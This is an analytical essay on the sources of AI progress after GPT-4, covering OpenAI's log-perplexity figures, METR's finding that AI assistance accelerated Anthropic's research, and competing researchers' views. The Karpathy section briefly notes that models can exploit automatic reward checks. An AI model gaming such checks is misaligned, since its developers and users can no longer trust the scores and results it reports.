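The average can also hide a larger improvement on the difficult tokens. Suppose 80% of the tokens are easy, such as closing brackets, and have a surprise of 0.1 for both models. For the overall average to fall from 0.91 to 0.76, the average surprise on the other 20% has to fall from 4.15 to 3.4. That doubles the typical probability of the correct token there, from 1.6% to 3.3%. Some of these difficult tokens determine what the program does, but others are arbitrary names that nobody could predict.

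Because of such arbitrary choices, no model could reach a log-perplexity of zero, and OpenAI says it doesn't know how low the value could go. This makes it very hard to convert the fall into a compute-equivalent gain. If the loss follows $L=E+aC^{-b}$, where $E$ is the lowest possible value and $C$ is training compute, the gain is

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}=\left(\frac{L_1-E}{L_2-E}\right)^{1/b}.$$

With the exponent $b=0.093$ from the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would be equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute if the lowest possible value is 0, 130 times if it is 0.5, and 1,200 times if it is 0.6. Their exponent comes from tiny models and different text, so none of these is an estimate for OpenAI. They only show how much the result depends on the lowest possible value, which nobody knows.

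### Two periods of progress

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but this measure barely changed. GPT-5, released four months before GPT-5.2, already scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which had a larger base model. He concludes that gains from pretraining returned with GPT-5.3.

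The first half of this reading agrees with other evidence. DeepSeek got R1-Zero's large gains without changing the base model. If OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis claims, the flat measure is unsurprising.

But OpenAI may still have improved its pretraining during those years. A developer can use a better pretraining method to lower the loss, or to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. A cheaper base model also makes reinforcement learning and long answers cheaper. OpenAI's figures don't include each model's size or training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much it gained this way.

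GPT-4.5 is also some evidence against a standstill. Mowshowitz notes that its log-perplexity was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI could therefore already train a clearly better base model than GPT-4's by early 2025. The flat stretch partly reflects which base models OpenAI chose for its main products. The cost of running a large model and the shortage of chips would both help explain that choice.

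The 2026 figures show that pretraining improved, but not how much of the gain in capability came from it. The record on the Epoch index rose by 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, while the previous 24 points took 29 months. However, the earlier period includes the first year after GPT-4, when the record hardly changed, and a different company set the later record. Developers also continued to expand reinforcement learning in 2026.

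OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A better base model or better post-training could have this effect, and OpenAI also cut its token prices by 20%, but the announcement doesn't separate these causes.

### Lower loss and the mathematics results

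OpenAI's most striking example of the benefits of better pretraining is in mathematics. Its staff had been testing the company's models on open problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began once they switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

Mowshowitz doesn't doubt this account, but points out that it doesn't establish that the lower log-perplexity caused the results, since nearly everything about the models keeps improving at the same time. OpenAI doesn't describe a test that would separate the effect of log-perplexity from that of the other improvements. Such a test would require giving an older base model the same post-training and inference compute as the newer one, then trying both on the same problems. If only the newer one solved them, that would be strong evidence that pretraining caused the improvement.

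Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. The measure can therefore track improvement in prediction, but so far it gives little indication of which tasks a model will be able to do next.

### How reliable the figures are

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published series may not correct for this change. The newer vocabulary is about twice as large, so it can cover some texts with fewer, longer tokens. A longer token is usually harder to predict because it contains more text.

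Suppose an old model reads a file as 1,000 tokens with an average surprise of 0.91, for a total of 910. A new model predicts the same file better, with a total surprise of 850, but its tokenizer divides the file into only 934 tokens. Its average is also 0.91, so the two models look equally good. An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It would not readily explain the fall in 2026, which came long after the switch to o200k.

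Dividing the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes removes this problem:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}.$$

A model with a log-perplexity of 0.82 nats per token and an average token length of 4 bytes scores 0.296 bits per byte. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.75 and an average token length of 3.6 bytes scores 0.301, so it predicts the text slightly worse despite its lower log-perplexity.

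Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. How much this matters depends more on the number of separate files than on the number of tokens, because tokens in the same file resemble each other. If the average surprise varied between files with a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 independent files would give each model's score a standard error of 0.03. Comparisons between models would be more precise, since every model is tested on the same files. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 0.15, but it could affect the order of models with similar scores. A few unusual projects could also distort the whole series if they make up much of the data.

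Using only code is a more serious limitation. A developer that adds more code to its pretraining data will probably improve on this test, even if the model gets no better at history or law. OpenAI acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. The mix of training data may also have changed in 2026, so part of the fall could be specific to programming.

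If OpenAI took the snapshot recently, newer models may have an advantage because they know software libraries that didn't exist when GPT-4 finished training. That would exaggerate progress. It would also make the lack of progress up to GPT-5.2 more surprising, since GPT-5.2 should have had this advantage over GPT-4.

Ord worries that the long flat stretch and sudden fall in the series are an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Outsiders can't settle the question without the test data, and OpenAI would need to repeat the measurement on other kinds of text to show that the same pattern appears outside its code.

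Even a perfect version of the measure would miss much of the effect of post-training. OpenAI says chains of thought greatly increase a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. The flat period is good evidence that something other than better next-token prediction drove OpenAI's progress, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning, longer answers and tools each contributed. The later fall doesn't mean post-training had started to contribute less.

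### Microsoft's result on the same test

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, soon reported that the company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with permission. The two companies' models use the same tokenizer, so the score is directly comparable with recent OpenAI scores. Suleyman said the score was in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

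This is probably the model that Microsoft announced in October as MAI-Base-2. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* (2026) describes it as a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion per token. Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in 38 days, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, the company claims that this pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have confirmed this claim.

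The result makes it less likely that the recent improvement is limited to OpenAI's models, since a second company, Microsoft, also scored well below GPT-4's 0.91. But Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, so it may have used some of the same methods.

Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 while it was still in post-training. Once the finished model is available, researchers could compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol. A large difference in performance despite similar base scores would suggest that post-training still matters a great deal, or that the code test misses important differences between base models. Similar performance could be partly due to similar post-training.

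### METR's study of Anthropic

METR first examined how fast finished models were improving, then asked what had changed in Anthropic's research. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access to information at Anthropic. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing their own successors.) METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in different areas, historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, staff surveys, and counts of the code teams had written. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

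METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

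That earlier period already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models, so METR's finding seems to describe a second acceleration, after the one Epoch AI found around the arrival of reasoning models.

The measured acceleration depends heavily on the earlier rate. In an invented example, a company gained 8 points a year at first and now gains 15.2, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the first period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 10 points a year, the acceleration is only about 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, an unusually slow first period may exaggerate the acceleration, as may the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check.

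Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR reached 1.9 after adding newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

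### What METR attributes to AI assistance

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Compute growing at its earlier rate may still have contributed a lot to Anthropic's progress. For example, if compute growth accounted for 4 of the original 8 points a year and its contribution stayed the same, the other causes would have had to rise from 4 to 11.2 points a year, or by a factor of 2.8, to produce the new total of 15.2.

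METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is about 80% and highly uncertain. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in the speed-up of late 2025, so AI's share has probably grown since then.

The 80% refers to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the earlier rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI assistance accounts for about 0.72 of it, or 38% of current progress. Without the extra assistance, the rate would be about 1.18, so on these numbers AI makes the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast.

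Anthropic's staff report much larger benefits. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because an individual's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

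A simple calculation shows how a large individual gain can produce a much smaller one for the company. If AI makes 60% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes

$$0.4+\frac{0.6}{12}=0.45$$

of the original time, so it goes only about 2.2 times as fast. The unchanged part might include waiting for training runs to finish or deciding which experiment to try next.

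In a separate analysis, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) based his estimate on the amount of code rather than people's opinions. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. More code doesn't translate directly into more research, but under several standard economic models he found that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output.

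In one common kind of model, research output is $Y=K^{a}R^{1-a}$, where $K$ is code, $R$ is all other work and $a$ is the importance of code. If $K$ rises eightfold and $R$ stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^a$, which is 2.3 for $a=0.4$ and 1.5 for $a=0.2$. The conclusion also assumes that a line of today's code is as useful as a line people wrote before, but AI systems may simply write longer programs. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

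Even if researchers try twice as many ideas, model capabilities may not improve twice as fast, because the best ideas may already have been tried and experiments need chips. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely for such reasons. Its staff changed their minds after seeing the internal data, which is some evidence of an acceleration, although readers can't see most of what convinced them.

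### Who finds an improvement and where it takes effect

AI assistance helps explain who finds improvements and how quickly, while pretraining, reinforcement learning and better data describe where those improvements take effect. If Claude writes a program that removes bad documents from the pretraining text, the gain comes from better pretraining data, and if it builds practice tasks for agents, the gain comes from reinforcement learning. AI assistance may have brought either gain forward by months, but giving it a separate share alongside the training stages would count the same improvement twice.

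For the same reason, METR's findings can't confirm or refute Mowshowitz's two-period reading. Anthropic's faster progress could have come from pretraining, post-training or both. A METR staff member who writes under the name Tenobrus said, in a personal capacity, that compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the acceleration. Developers can improve efficiency at either stage, so this doesn't show where the gains came from.

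OpenAI attributes the fall in its models' log-perplexity in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. This gives AI assistance a smaller role than METR's estimate does, but the two don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI was explaining an improvement in pretraining, while METR was explaining why the overall progress of another company's models had sped up. The two companies may also use AI differently.

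People still direct the research at both companies. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. This assistance can't explain much of the early progress after GPT-4, when models were far less useful for research, and is a plausible major cause of progress only near the end of the period.

### What Anthropic withheld

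METR's full report is about 100 pages long, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the public version, including historical efficiency data for pretraining and reinforcement learning. That data could have helped readers estimate how much each contributed to model improvements. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that the full report also contains Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's log-perplexity scores, but says he has no inside information.

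Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers, and accepted that removing the details made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

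METR has some independence from Anthropic. It runs on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR said Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration under way at the time.

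McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish within weeks its own analysis of the pace of its progress. That analysis would need to show how pretraining and reinforcement learning each changed over time to help explain where the gains came from, because another estimate of the overall pace would not show how much each contributed.

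## How researchers read the evidence

Several prominent researchers have said publicly what they think changed after GPT-4. They disagree, and some made predictions that the results of 2026 can test.

### Pretraining as the source of ability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a language model's abilities come mainly from learning to compress text. In his November 2026 post for OpenAI, he describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as mostly "harnessing the intelligence" that pretraining has produced.

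Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. If a model gives the next token a probability of $p$, a standard coding method can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. With a log-perplexity of $L$, the average is

$$\text{bits per token}=\frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

A passage of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,313 bits to encode with GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91, and 1,096 bits with the 0.76 of OpenAI's recent mathematics model. A model can shorten the encoding only by finding regularities in the passage. If the passage contains a program followed by its output, for example, working out what the program does makes the output easier to predict.

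Pachocki's best evidence is the history of OpenAI's own models. As their predictions improved, GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought. None of these abilities needed a separately designed technique. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then depended on GPT-4's use of a chain of thought, because it needs a model that sometimes reasons its way to a correct answer.

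His post also contains the main evidence against a simple version of this view. He grants that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a measure of pretraining leaves out at least half of what matters. Pachocki can reply that the ability was already latent in the base model, but someone could say this after any success, so the claim needs a test it could fail.

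OpenAI could test Pachocki's view by giving GPT-4's base model the same post-training as GPT-5.2, whose base has a similar log-perplexity. If the old base then performed about as well as GPT-5.2, it must already have had what it needed in 2023, as that view implies. If it did much worse, the newer base would have some important quality that log-perplexity doesn't capture, though that quality could still come from pretraining.

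A more direct challenge would be a trained model that takes steps its base model almost never takes, even when researchers test each step separately. The experiments on small models mostly found that reinforcement learning made existing steps more reliable, which let the models finish problems they had almost never finished before. This supports Pachocki on where the individual steps came from, but less so on why the model can now solve the whole problem.

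The training stages are also getting harder to separate, as Pachocki acknowledges. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the research institute Ai2, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee in December 2024 that developers had started adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. Some of the pretraining text can also come from earlier models, as it did for DeepSeek's V3-Base. Part of a new base model's ability may therefore come from an older model's reinforcement learning, and researchers could not tell this from a lower log-perplexity.

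When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki told reporters to expect significant improvements soon and much larger ones later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. His forecast was successful. Within months, GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness. But Pachocki could see OpenAI's unreleased work, so the forecast is weak evidence for his theory.

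Later training can be difficult and important even if it is "elicitation". In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki discusses extending reinforcement learning to longer tasks that are harder to check. His view is compatible with reasoning models having had a new source of reward and used more computation at answer time. He mainly disputes that later training was "fundamental" in one of the four senses, that of creating new abilities.

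### Reasoning models as a break with the past

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and not just an incremental improvement in his December 2024 post for ARC Prize on the model's results.

Chollet thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of small programs learned from human text. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that fits best and runs it. With suitable training data, this can produce any level of skill at a familiar task, but it fails when no stored program fits. The model must then combine parts of old programs into a new one. Chollet argued that o3 does this by writing a chain of thought, which acts as a program in ordinary language.

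François Chollet pointed out that models had gained only five percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, although developers had greatly increased their size and training data. A method that simply tried large numbers of possible programs had scored up to 50% years earlier. This is good evidence that making models larger was a poor way to solve these puzzles. It is weaker evidence about o3's method, because OpenAI had also trained the version of o3 it tested on many of the public puzzles.

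Chollet also wrote that o3's improvement over the GPT series proves that "architecture is everything". He seems to have used "architecture" to mean the whole method, including what the system does while answering, so people who think the transformer barely changed can agree with him. If the word means only the design of the neural network, DeepSeek's results contradict his claim, since R1-Zero made its large gains with the same network as V3.

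Parts of his explanation have held up less well. He speculated that a second model guided o3 through a search, but OpenAI's staff had described o1 as a single model writing one chain of thought. He also believed that o3 relied on chains labelled by human experts and could not learn the skill by itself. A month later, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which had learned to reason without worked solutions. This shows that such systems don't need chains labelled by experts, although it doesn't show how OpenAI trained o3.

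Chollet's post suggested that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next set of puzzles, even with a lot of computation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of more than 15,000 competition entries scored 24%. The competition didn't test o3, so this confirms only that the puzzles were hard. The report also names the main theme of 2025 as the "refinement loop", in which software repeatedly improves a program for one task. Chollet therefore still emphasised adaptation at answer time, though his focus had moved from searching through chains of thought to improving a candidate solution.

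GPT-6 Astra gave this view stronger support in September 2026. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people to learn an unfamiliar game, even once they could solve it. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that its expectation had been wrong and described Astra as a step change, in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication.

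The games gave no instructions, so it's hard to explain the result as recall of a memorised solution. But they were small and fully predictable, with a definite goal. ARC Prize doesn't claim the result would carry over to open-ended work.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts more emphasis on training. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), he says that developers had for years used a stable recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2025, they added a major stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. He considers the older forms of post-training short and computationally minor. Automatic checks allowed the new stage to run much longer, and it improved models so cheaply that companies gave it computation they had intended for pretraining.

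Karpathy concluded that most of the progress in 2025 came from using up an "overhang" of gains that the new training stage had made available. He says models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning runs became much longer. The programmer Simon Willison calls this his favourite explanation of why the method mattered.

OpenAI's later figures agree with Karpathy's account, which he wrote in December 2025. Almost a year later, OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.2's base model, also from December 2025, predicted text about as well as GPT-4's. The figures don't include the models' sizes, so they can't confirm what he wrote about size. His account also covers only 2025, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning remained the main source of progress in 2026, when OpenAI's base models improved sharply.

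He was too confident in calling rewards from automatic checks impossible to game, since models can exploit these checks too. But this doesn't undermine his larger point that such rewards can support far more training than a learned reward model can.

Karpathy comes close to saying that reinforcement learning created new abilities. He argues that developers could not have taught the best reasoning strategies from examples, because nobody knew which chains of thought would work best for a language model. The model had to find them by trial and error. Pachocki could accept this argument and still say that reinforcement learning taught the model to use what it had learned in pretraining. The experiments by Venhoff and colleagues are consistent with both views, since the base model seemed to have the reasoning behaviours already, but later training taught it when to use them.

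Karpathy also warned that benchmark scores might exaggerate the improvement. Benchmarks usually have automatic checks, so developers can build similar tasks and train models on them. A model could then score very high on benchmarks but fail in surprising ways on other tasks. METR found that pattern in its November 2026 evaluations, with rapid gains on checkable tasks and much weaker results on tasks that call for judgment.

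### What sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't deny that language models have improved. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where the next symbol is fairly predictable. He expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that understand the physical world. He argued that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

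LeCun explains the difference with a calculation reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A large model might train on 20 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send 2 megabytes a second to the brain, the child has taken in roughly 100 terabytes of visual data.

The calculation shows that text leaves out most of what a child experiences, but not that the child learns from all of that experience. Successive images are usually almost identical, so much of the visual data is redundant, and children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason. Dwarkesh Patel counted only language and found that people learn from far less data than models do. Children get more data than models in the first comparison and people get less in the second, but both suggest that people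 learn differently from language models.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It compresses what it observes into a description and predicts the next description. For a video of a falling leaf, it might predict where the leaf will land without predicting exactly how it flutters. A robot using one version moved objects it had not seen before. The broader version of the idea is a world model, which would predict the results of possible actions so that a system can plan. So far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

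Few of LeCun's claims have a deadline, which makes them hard to check. Before leaving Meta, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still considers language models a dead end. Progress in mathematics doesn't refute either statement. The first is also only about scaling alone, and developers did much more than scale up GPT-4.

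One of his older arguments has fared badly. In talks in 2023, LeCun reasoned that if every token has a chance $e$ of taking an answer irreversibly off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

$$P=(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.001$, a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes, but reasoning models often do better when they write more, because they can notice a mistake and go back. This removes one reason to think that generating text token by token must fail on long problems, but it doesn't affect his argument about the physical world.

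Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, granted on launch day that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance. He also thought it vindicated his view, because ARC Prize had found that Astra built symbolic models of the games.

The evidence for this is the notes Astra carried forward. It wrote them in its own shorthand for each game, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` for a sequence of moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to navigate a maze, predict the movements of guards, and compare those predictions with what it observed.

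Whether this vindicates Marcus depends on what counts as a hybrid system. The results support his view that explicit symbols help with planning, and a neural network that writes and runs its own programs can reasonably be called a hybrid. But Astra apparently chose the shorthand itself, which counts against the stronger claim that developers must build the symbols and rules into the system. Marcus also noted that outsiders know little about how Astra works, which further limits how far the results can vindicate him.

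Marcus expected Astra to do best on tasks with automatic checks and to have many problems with open-ended work. METR's later results agree with the first part, though they covered several models. He also has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. On 3 September, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. Three days later, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he thought Astra might be able to do one or two. The bet is still open, but his position is slightly weaker.

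Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, said in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. In the interview with Lee, Lambert explained that Sutskever thought so because there is only one internet and developers had already used most of it. Sutskever later called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

OpenAI's results in 2026 proved Sutskever wrong if he meant that base models would stop improving. He may have been right if he meant that more of the same text and computation would no longer be enough. OpenAI attributes most of its recent gains in pretraining to long-term research and investment in compute, which resembles his description of research with big computers. His statement was too vague for these results to show which reading is correct.

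His own company, Safe Superintelligence, offered little evidence for a different approach. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reported in the summer of 2026 that the company had kept its work almost entirely secret, even though Nvidia had invested $5 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that its first model would update its own parameters while reading. That would be a fundamental change in how a model learns, but neither the speculation nor Nvidia's investment shows that it works.

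### Many modest improvements

Progress could also come from many small improvements whose effects multiply. Ten changes that each make training 25% more efficient would together make it $1.25^{10}\approx9.3$ times as efficient. No single change would seem fundamental, but the combined gain would be about as large as the tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated for reasoning.

Lambert's description of his work comes close to this view. He told Lee that developers have "many different tools" for post-training and use them in very different amounts. A team decides which tests and behaviours it cares about, then collects suitable questions and applies several kinds of training to them. He also expected pretraining and post-training to become more closely connected. But he has argued elsewhere that reinforcement learning on checkable answers could explain what OpenAI had shown of o1, and he doesn't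 say that all the tools matter equally.

The gains researchers have measured are also very uneven. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes accounted for 88% of the efficiency gain they reconstructed for the years before GPT-4. If all improvements since GPT-4 together made models ten times as efficient each year for three years, the total gain would be a factor of 1,000. A tenfold gain from reasoning would then be a third of the total on a logarithmic scale. These figures are very rough, but they show how many smaller improvements could together matter more than one large one.

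The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide the causes. Reasoning training can count as one large improvement or several modest ones, because it combines a learning algorithm with reliable checks, suitable problems and room for long answers. Researchers could divide almost any large cause in the same way.

A better way to compare causes is to ask what would have happened without each one. If DeepSeek had built V3 without a mixture of experts, it could probably have reached similar performance with about twice as much computation. Without reinforcement learning, R1-Zero would have remained a base model that solved 15.6% of AIME problems instead of 77.9%. By this standard, some improvements were large, even though they depended on others.

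### Disagreements about facts and about words

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 80%. Pachocki could say that the training elicited a latent ability, and Karpathy could say that the model had discovered a new strategy. They could still agree on both success rates, that the network's design stayed the same, and that the source of the reward changed. They would then disagree only about how often a model has to succeed before it counts as having an ability.

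LeCun and Chollet could similarly disagree about Astra without disputing each other's description of the system. LeCun could say that nothing fundamental has changed because Astra is still a language model, while Chollet could point to its ability to learn an unfamiliar game. The word "architecture" causes the same confusion when one person uses it for the network and another for the whole system.

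Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could settle them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well GPT-4's base model would do with modern post-training. If training on checkable tasks also improved a model's judgment in areas it wasn't trained on, the sceptics would have less reason to expect a lasting gap.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as log-perplexity falls to about 0.7, while LeCun expects the next breakthrough from models of the physical world. Both could be right if language models keep improving at research and programming while robots need a different method. A language model that learned new physical tasks from a few hours of practice would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. If base models reached 0.7 without any important new abilities, even after good post-training, Pachocki's measure would have failed its clearest test so far.
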